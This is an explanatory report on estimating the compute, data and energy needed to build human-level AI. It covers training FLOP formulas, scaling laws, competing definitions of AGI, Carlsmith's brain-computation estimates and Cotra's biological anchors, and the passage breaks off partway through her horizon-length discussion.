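# Compute, data and energy needed to reach human-level AI

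## What do "human-level", "compute" and "data" mean here?

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence often start by estimating the computation, data and electricity needed to build a machine that does intellectual work as well as people do. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all based predictions on the number of operations per second in a human brain, Moravec as early as 1988. Others have since based their estimates on the whole history of animal evolution, the way AI systems improve as they grow, or the systems that companies now sell. These estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

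The gap matters in practice because a government or company could probably hide a project that needs a few hundred specialised chips, but would find it much harder to hide one that needs hundreds of thousands. Part of the gap, though, comes from differing definitions. Authors may use "human-level AI" to mean different machines and "compute" to mean different quantities.

### The units

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set during training. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. The network guesses whether a photo contains a dog or a cat, receives the right answer, and a program adjusts the parameters to make it more likely to be right about similar photos. A language model learns from text in the same way. Its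 developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model guesses each next token. Running the trained model to get output is called inference.

Compute is an amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip, a cluster of chips or (by estimate) a brain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the research organisation's database of AI models, calculates the compute used to train ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Training took the equivalent of one V100 chip working for about 2,500 days. A V100 can reach 125 trillion FLOP/s, but large training runs typically get only 30–50% of their chips' peak speed. At 30%, the total comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

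There is a second way to get the total, which needs no knowledge of the chips. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a pass backward, at about twice the price. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added these up to get the rule that most of the field still uses:

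training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 model, is a convenient test of the formula because Meta published its parameter count, training tokens and compute. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters times 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports the same figure.

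The rule holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula should include only those active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion on any one token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts its training at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure about thirty times too high. The rule also omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in the context, which is minor for short texts but grows with their length.

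For many important models, outsiders know neither the parameter count nor the chips used. Epoch AI therefore grades its compute estimates by how accurate they should be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is graded "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reporting.

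Forecasters care about compute because error falls with it in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes and measured the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew. A formula fitted to such curves is a scaling law. Theirs makes the loss proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that neither data nor model size holds the model back, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. A later version, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, has the form

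L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and E the error that remains however large the other two become. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their training runs. What such a law predicts is loss. At what loss a model could do an accountant's job is a separate matter, and anyone who wants a figure for human-level AI has to supply that link by some other argument.

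"Data" has become harder to define. For most of the history of language models, it meant text written by people, which could be counted in tokens (1.8 trillion for Llama 2, about 15 trillion for Llama 3). Since 2024, companies have put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and learns from their scores. This report uses "evaluation" to mean running one attempt and scoring it so that the model can improve, although the AI industry more often uses the word for a test of a finished model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three steps for every token of an attempt: a forward pass to write it (2 FLOP per parameter), a forward pass through a second model for reference (2), and the usual training step (6), for a total of 10 FLOP per parameter per token. The developer is in effect using compute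 to produce data, so a shortage of one can increase the need for the other.

### Which machine?

The broadest term is "transformative AI", which describes an effect on the world without specifying what the machine can do. Ajeya Cotra used it in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which are quantities from biology used to guess the compute required. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) uses it too. Karnofsky, who summarized Cotra's report, uses the term PASTA for something closer to a skill. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely abandoned the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and tracks a series of narrower milestones, the first of which concerns programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with good records, uses the strictest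 definition of these.

| Target | Who uses it | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Epoch AI | Wide use brings a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution |
| PASTA | Karnofsky | AI automates essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | AI replaces the entire coding staff of a project to build AGI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | AI does all AI research and development, which makes human researchers obsolete |
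| AGI, 2026 panel definition | Forecasting Research Institute | A product on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

These definitions are far from interchangeable. An automated coder could exist for years while AI remained unable to practise law or teach, and the panel definition would still be unmet. Even the definition of a single milestone can shift a little between editions. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Survey answers are also sensitive to wording. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, produced a median of 2047 for machines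 that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. It is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer than the first.

A less demanding definition of "human-level" gives a smaller compute estimate, and this effect can outweigh every other factor. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson compared AGI with an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His best guess was that AGI takes 10,000 times more effective compute, a measure that allows for better algorithms. The results page for his model, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP for AGI, so the same ratio would put the 20% AI at roughly 10³² FLOP. Both figures reflect one person's views about two different levels of capability, though a reader who saw them without their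 definitions might think they came from a disagreement about AI.

### Needed with which algorithm, and when?

Davidson's 10³⁶ comes with a qualification, "using 2022 algorithms", and every figure of this kind needs one. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, which is what "algorithmic progress" means, so the physical requirement for a fixed target falls from year to year (how fast is a contested matter). Effective compute is a device for putting different years on one scale: multiply the physical compute by the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. In an illustration of his that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving publishes, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. On that assumption, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as follows:

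- in 2020: 10²⁴ physical FLOP × 1 = 10²⁴ effective FLOP
- in 2025: 10²⁴ physical FLOP × 10 = 10²⁵ effective FLOP

The same chips, running for the same time, have done ten times as much in 2020 terms.

Effective compute is a useful measure, but it can be slightly misleading. To say that new software is ten times as efficient, one has to specify the capability being reached, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that effective compute can't be defined without some measure of capability. The update adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught". Multiplying physical compute by software efficiency also assumes that new ideas only reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Davidson is explicit that in his framework AGI comes from improving and scaling up the present approach, not from a new kind of algorithm. An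 idea that changed which tasks a machine can learn at all would fit badly into this formula.

"Needed" can also mean either enough or the least possible. Epoch AI's Direct Approach extrapolates a scaling law to the point where a human judge could no longer reliably tell the model's scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than training a very large model to imitate it. Estimates based on a known method nearly always have this limit: they can show how much compute would probably be enough, but not the minimum.

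### Four costs that get mixed up

The compute figure people usually quote is for the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. For Llama 3, that is the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP above. Sources differ on whether the figure includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Epoch AI's documentation puts fine-tuning in a separate column, whereas Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the same database, describes the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning.

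Developers run experiments before the final training run. To choose the mixture of text for Llama 3, Meta's team trained several small models on a candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would do, repeated this for other mixtures, and then trained a larger model on the chosen candidate as a check. They do not report how much compute this took, and companies seldom do. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, is an exception. Its logged production runs took about 2 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), less than a quarter of the 9 million allocated to the project over its whole duration. The rest has to cover later stages of training, tests, trial variations, some unlogged production work and perhaps idle time. The project also continued the training of models that Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, had built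 from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. That earlier training used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of energy and the logged later runs used 1.1, so the 1.1 figure alone leaves out most of the energy that went into the model.

Inference compute grows with use. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest Llama 3 uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each input or output token, so it would have to process about 47 trillion tokens before inference used as much compute as the final training run. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition limits the cost of running a system but not the cost of training it. A system that matched the best professionals but cost fifty times their wages to run would not meet the definition, no matter how little it cost to build.

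A FLOP count includes little of the work of collecting data. For Llama 3, that work meant extracting text from web pages, removing duplicates by URL, document and line, and filtering for quality with classifiers trained on Llama 2's judgements. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule leaves out both engineers' time and the training of Llama 2. When a model learns from scored attempts, somebody also has to build the tasks and a way of scoring them, which Karnofsky thinks could be prohibitively difficult for the work that matters most.

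### Two views of what sets the cost

Behind the numbers there is a disagreement about why human-level AI should be expensive in the first place.

On one view, training runs are huge because present methods are crude, and the scale makes up for something nobody yet understands about how to learn. Karnofsky allows for this when he writes that researchers might find far superior approaches that train much more efficiently. One candidate he mentions is meta-learning, in which a system practises the task of learning itself. If this view is right, estimates based on present methods mostly reflect how little we know about learning. The hard part would be finding the missing idea, after which training would take little compute.

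On the other view, the resources go into repeated evaluation. A learner has to try a task many times and find out how each try went, so the total is the number of tries multiplied by the resources each one takes. A million tries at a task that takes an hour involve 3,600 times as much activity as a million tries at a task that takes a second. Cleverness helps, but a good deal of the information about what works can only come from trying things. This also applies to research, where people look for better learning methods by running experiments and scoring them, so the insight needed on the first view may itself require many evaluations. One learner's learning is usually called the inner loop, and the search for a better way to learn, whether by evolution or a laboratory, is called the outer loop.

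The strength of the second view depends largely on whether long tasks can be split into short ones. Karnofsky gives the example of an essay. A model that has practised writing a good next sentence a million times might write a whole essay by repeating that step, without having practised on a million essays. If scientific research can be split this way, each try takes little time and compute to evaluate, and the second view is much weaker. Otherwise, each try may take days or months.

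The two views also imply different patterns in the historical record. If a missing insight determines the resources needed, single ideas should occasionally cut the compute for a given performance by a very large factor, and a small group with modest hardware should be able to find these ideas and show that they work. If evaluation determines the resources needed, gains should come mostly from many small improvements, laboratories should spend heavily on experiments as well as on final runs, and ideas that look good on a small model should often need testing on a large one before anyone can trust them.

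## How much computing does a human brain do?

The brain is the only thing known to do human-level intellectual work, so forecasters have often used it as their starting point. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, is probably the most detailed attempt at an estimate. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. Eight V100 chips running at peak speed would supply that much.

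Like Epoch AI's Direct Approach, Carlsmith's estimate gives an amount of compute that is probably enough, not the minimum. The brain doesn't run on floating-point operations, so Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example is made of steel. He can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

### Counting signals between neurons

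Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, and at each one it makes the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synaptic weight, which resembles a parameter in an artificial network. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends, so Carlsmith argues that a model can omit everything else. He counts the spikes arriving at synapses and allows some arithmetic for each:

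FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

- low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Many earlier estimates assumed that each neuron spikes 10 or even 100 times per second. Carlsmith thinks these rates are too high, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. One FLOP covers adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The allowance of 100 FLOPs leaves room for complications, such as the way the current through a synapse rises and fades after each spike.

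A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of differential equations for the currents through a cell's membrane, though he expects many computational neuroscientists to find that unnecessary. He guesses that learning fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He doubts that the brain's other kinds of signalling, including chemicals that diffuse between cells, add much, because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

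The estimate depends heavily on two of these assumptions. One is that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At a thousand steps per second, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, each taking at least one FLOP. The other assumption is that neurons are fairly simple. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer artificial network to reproduce the spikes of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron, and Carlsmith calculates that giving every neuron such a network could take the total to 10²¹ FLOP/s. However, nobody knows how much of that model's detail the brain uses. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a different model neuron with over 90% accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying one nonlinear function.

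Carlsmith finds the arguments for a figure below his range stronger than those for one above it, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

### Three other routes to a number

The functional method starts from an artificial system that does the same job as one part of the brain, then scales up. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives two estimates based on the retina, the layer of the eye that first processes an image. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Artificial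 networks that predict its output better use something like 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. The two estimates for the retina alone differ by at least four orders of magnitude, even though researchers can measure both its input and its output.

The other version uses the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping pace with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, this sort of recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and a network fully as good as a person would need 100 times the compute:

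10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Other guesses range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls them "very made-up", so their agreement with the mechanistic range is weak evidence for it.

The limit method uses physics to estimate the most computing that matching the brain could require. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary FLOP erase bits. A perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The figure drops to 10²¹ if the operations use 8-bit numbers and to 10¹⁹ with current designs for multiplier circuits. Matching the brain could require more than this, because the brain may not compute in anything like FLOP, and in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Still, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were quite confident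 that the true requirement is far lower.

The communication method estimates the brain's computing from how fast information moves around it. A standard supercomputer test measures how many links in a random network a machine can follow each second. AI Impacts, a research group, counted each spike crossing a synapse as following one link, and estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links per second. Eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link per second. At that ratio, the brain would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, made a rougher comparison and thought the brain's communication was no better than a V100's, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

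| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes at synapses and neuron firing | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Edge detection, or networks that predict retinal output | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | An image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Minimum energy to erase a bit | Ceiling of 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Rate at which information moves | 10¹⁴ or less, up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

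Overall, Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. That threshold is a million times his central estimate, so he ruled out little. He also warned that his experts weren't a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people inclined towards low estimates.

### Why copying a brain costs more

There are also much larger estimates, but most of them are of something different. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated what it would take to run a copy of a human brain at various levels of detail. The figures below come from that work, as restated by Carlsmith and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

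| What the copy includes | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, treated as analog units | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Detailed electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees expected the level of detail needed to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, a range over which the computing required varies by a factor of ten million. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating a human brain at the molecular level in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

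*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the brain's outputs by the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only produces the same outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might write convincingly in that person's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. Carlsmith's question is only about outputs. A machine can do an accountant's work without having any particular accountant's memories or reaching its answers the way that person would.

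Reproducing a system's internal causes can take far more computing than necessary when only the output matters. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or much more slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo game console ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

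The people who wrote those looser copies knew which details they could skip. Nobody knows this about the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the field's central unsolved problems. An emulator includes more biology partly to make up for this, so some of the computing in the table is needed because we don't understand how the brain works.

The experimental evidence so far is mixed. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the emulation report, had more success with the fruit fly. He and his colleagues modelled over 127,000 neurons with simple equations and fitted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. They left out direct electrical connections between cells and most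 chemical modulation. The model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. That is good evidence for simple models, although most of the tests concerned two well-studied circuits, for feeding and grooming.

### Could a gaming card be enough?

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for a figure at the low end. He gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 could run such an AI at 20% of human speed or better. Both probabilities assume that people know the right algorithm and have had about three years to make it efficient.

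He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method but uses lower numbers. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because only some neurons have the thousands of synapses typical of large cells in the cortex, and a firing rate closer to 0.1 per second than to 1. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is plenty. He therefore considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, slightly above the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. He believes that sensibly implementing the brain's algorithm, rather than simulating its neurons, might reduce the computation needed by another factor of 100, but he acknowledges that he gives no justification for that number.

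A processor also has to fetch the numbers it works on, and the 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory. Byrnes therefore needed to know how much information a brain has learned. He reasoned as follows:

1. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and it holds perhaps 100 times as much vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge as any one person. A person's share is then about 1 gigabyte, or roughly 10¹⁰ bits.
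2. About 10% of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind.
3. If the rest stores information at the same density, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, or 10¹¹ bits.

Ten gigabytes spread over 10¹⁴ synapses is about 0.001 bits per synapse. As a check, Byrnes notes that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also take 10 gigabytes, and he thinks that rate is, if anything, too high. The card could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

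In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A commenter had pointed out Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. With efficient compression the books might take up only about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which compress less well, so Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. He also conceded that he had not carefully distinguished the useful information a learner has stored from the capacity it needs to learn. A brain may have to keep track of a vast number of tentative hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence later supports one of them, and a count of what an adult knows leaves out the space this takes.

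Byrnes kept his headline probabilities, saying that he had already allowed for errors of this size. But with the first correction, to 100 gigabytes, the card could read everything only ten times a second, and the data would no longer fit in its 24 gigabytes of memory. The system would have to keep most of its knowledge in slower storage and load what it needed. Byrnes thinks people work roughly this way, since a hint can often bring back a memory they couldn't recall unaided. That is a reasonable guess, but it means the single-card estimate depends on a further assumption about an algorithm that nobody has written.

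### Memory may matter more than arithmetic

Carlsmith's estimates assume a machine with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. He acknowledges that this is an idealisation and that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly judge that simulations of mammal brains now reach the limits of memory capacity and the connections between chips before they reach the limits of processing power.

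Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, raised this objection in the comments on Byrnes's post. He accepts about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. But a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only on dense grids of numbers, and the brain's connections are sparse. A dense version of the same network would be mostly zeros, and Cannell thinks it would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The card would also have to fetch roughly one byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second, but it can fetch only 10¹². On that estimate, one brain-sized model needs about 100 cards. Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, assumed one byte per synapse, which gave 68 terabytes of weights. He estimated that around 17 data-centre chips could do the arithmetic at their peak speed, but that storing all the weights would take about 960 chips of an older type.

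Byrnes replied that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to copy each synapse. He also doubted Cannell's suggestion that the brain uses so many synapses in order to reduce computation. By Byrnes's figures, a tenth of the cortex does about 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take, ten times the 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP needed to run GPT-3 forward and backward once. But the standard rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 10¹² FLOP for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. That reduces the difference to about threefold, which is too small for such a rough comparison to establish. Cannell estimates that the two use roughly the same amount of computation.

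The engineer and Byrnes disagreed about whether a chip must store something like the brain's whole network or only what the network has learned. The engineer's estimate of 68 terabytes is nearly 7,000 times Byrnes's original estimate of 10 gigabytes. They differed far less about how fast the brain computes.

### Same task, same computation?

All of these estimates treat the brain as evidence about how much computing its tasks require. For some tasks it is clearly a poor guide. Christiano has pointed out that a program can play chess much better than any human while using far less computing than an insect's brain does. People use a great deal of neural machinery on chess because that is the machinery they have. The same might be true of science, in which case even 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could be far too high. But Christiano also expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the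 most efficient possible and use most of its resources, and no one knows whether research is one of those tasks.

A machine that matches the brain on a test may work differently inside. Image classifiers reached roughly human accuracy on a standard set of 1,000 categories, and their internal activity predicts activity in the visual cortex better than most alternatives do. Yet tiny changes to a picture that a person would ignore can fool them. When Cannell cited similar research to argue that language models and the brain's language areas perform mostly the same computations, Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose the visual cortex were a convolutional network, which reuses one set of parameters across the whole image, and scientists knew only of networks that don't do this. Their network would learn similar features in similar layers, and they might conclude that they had found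 the brain's method. But they would have missed the reuse of parameters, which lets a convolutional network learn from fewer examples.

Byrnes thinks the most likely way for his estimate to be badly wrong is that the brain relies on some principle that saves many orders of magnitude of computing, and that AI researchers never find it and use more computing instead. The brain would still need only 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the machines people built would need far more.

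### Running a mind and producing one

An estimate in FLOP/s describes the hardware that could run a finished mind, but not how to create the software. Training a system can take far more computing than using it once. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself during training.

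Computers that meet Carlsmith's central estimate have existed for years. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times the speed he thought was probably enough, but nobody had software that could make it do a person's job.

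## How were brain estimates turned into a training cost, and how did the forecasts fare?

To estimate the total computing needed for training from the brain's speed, a forecaster has to assume how long training lasts. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt ("TAI" is transformative AI). It makes six estimates, each starting from a different biological quantity, and gives each one a probability. The smallest starts from the computing that one person's brain does as the person grows up. The largest, about 10¹⁴ times the smallest, starts from the computing done by every animal brain since the first neurons. All six assume the algorithms of 2020.

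### One lifetime of learning

The simplest of the six is the lifetime anchor. Cotra took Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and supposed that a newborn needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is small. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 later took 38 times the lifetime figure without becoming a substitute for an adult professional, so 10²⁴ FLOP is clearly not enough with present methods.

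Cotra multiplied the brain-based estimate by about 1,000, a factor she admits was somewhat arbitrary, to get a median of 10²⁷ FLOP. Her main reason was that neural networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a human professional trains for a few years. Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution gave them, such as a rough sense of how objects move or what faces look like, and a machine would have to get this some other way.

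Even after the adjustment, she gave the lifetime anchor only a 5% chance of being right. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have spent much more. If 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a machine that transforms the economy, she argued, one of those companies would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

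Of the six anchors, the lifetime anchor comes closest to the view that the cost depends on a missing insight. A child's brain already has a very good way of learning, so the calculation counts only the compute one learner uses to learn. Someone who could write down that method might need little more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but the calculation leaves out whatever it would take to find it.

### Brain size times experience

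Cotra put most of her probability on three "neural network" anchors, which share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of activity a person would fit into one second, however fast the computer runs. K × P^α is the number of samples the model must learn from, where P is its number of parameters and K and α are constants fitted to existing networks. H, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is the length of each sample in subjective seconds.

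*Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of H, which is the amount of data a model has to process, on average, before a developer can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model helped. Each guess at the next word gives a little evidence straight away, but if the task is to run a company, it may take months to tell which of two similar managers is better.

Cotra filled in the other terms as follows:

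1. She set F at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolution's.
2. Existing networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she thought a model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second to keep up with a person. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, a little below the number of synapses in a brain.
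3. For existing networks, she estimated that the number of samples needed grows with roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. With K at 1,700, a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, or around two per parameter.

With those values fixed, the answer depends on how long each sample lasts:

- short horizon (32 seconds): 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP
- medium horizon (8.8 hours): 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP
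- long horizon (one year): 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Cotra used a range of values for each term instead of a single number, and her medians were lower, at 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸. With either method, the same model learning from the same number of samples can need at least a million times as much compute, depending on how long useful feedback takes to arrive.

The exponent α is uncertain too. A reader commenting on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* calculated that an exponent of 0.3 would imply about 10⁷ samples and an exponent of 1.6 about 10²⁴. The post's author still thought the exponent was more likely than not to be about 1, and was more worried about the horizon.

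### How long is the horizon?

Cotra also considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought that anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

Her argument for a long horizon starts from how quickly people learn. A machine that could replace workers across the economy, or take over the hardest parts of science, would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard way of training networks is far less efficient, and decades of use haven't improved it dramatically. So she doubted that researchers would design a fast learner by hand, and thought they would more likely get one through meta-learning, as the product of a slow training method. Evolution seems to have done something similar by favouring animals that learned well, over generations that lasted months or years. Finding out which of two slightly different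 animals learns better might require watching them for much of their lives.

If this is right, researchers should have been able to produce small fast learners cheaply, but by 2020 they had produced few. Cotra answered by estimating the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, with a horizon of one hour. She assumed that the smallest model able to do this would fall between a bee and a mouse in scale, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Her formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody would have paid that for a program that learns video games, so the lack of one was only weak evidence against her view.

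She also had several reasons to think the horizon might be much shorter:

- Adults praise a child for doing homework tonight, although the benefit comes years later. In the same way, people who know which behaviour pays off can reward a model for it immediately.
- A long piece of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn separately.
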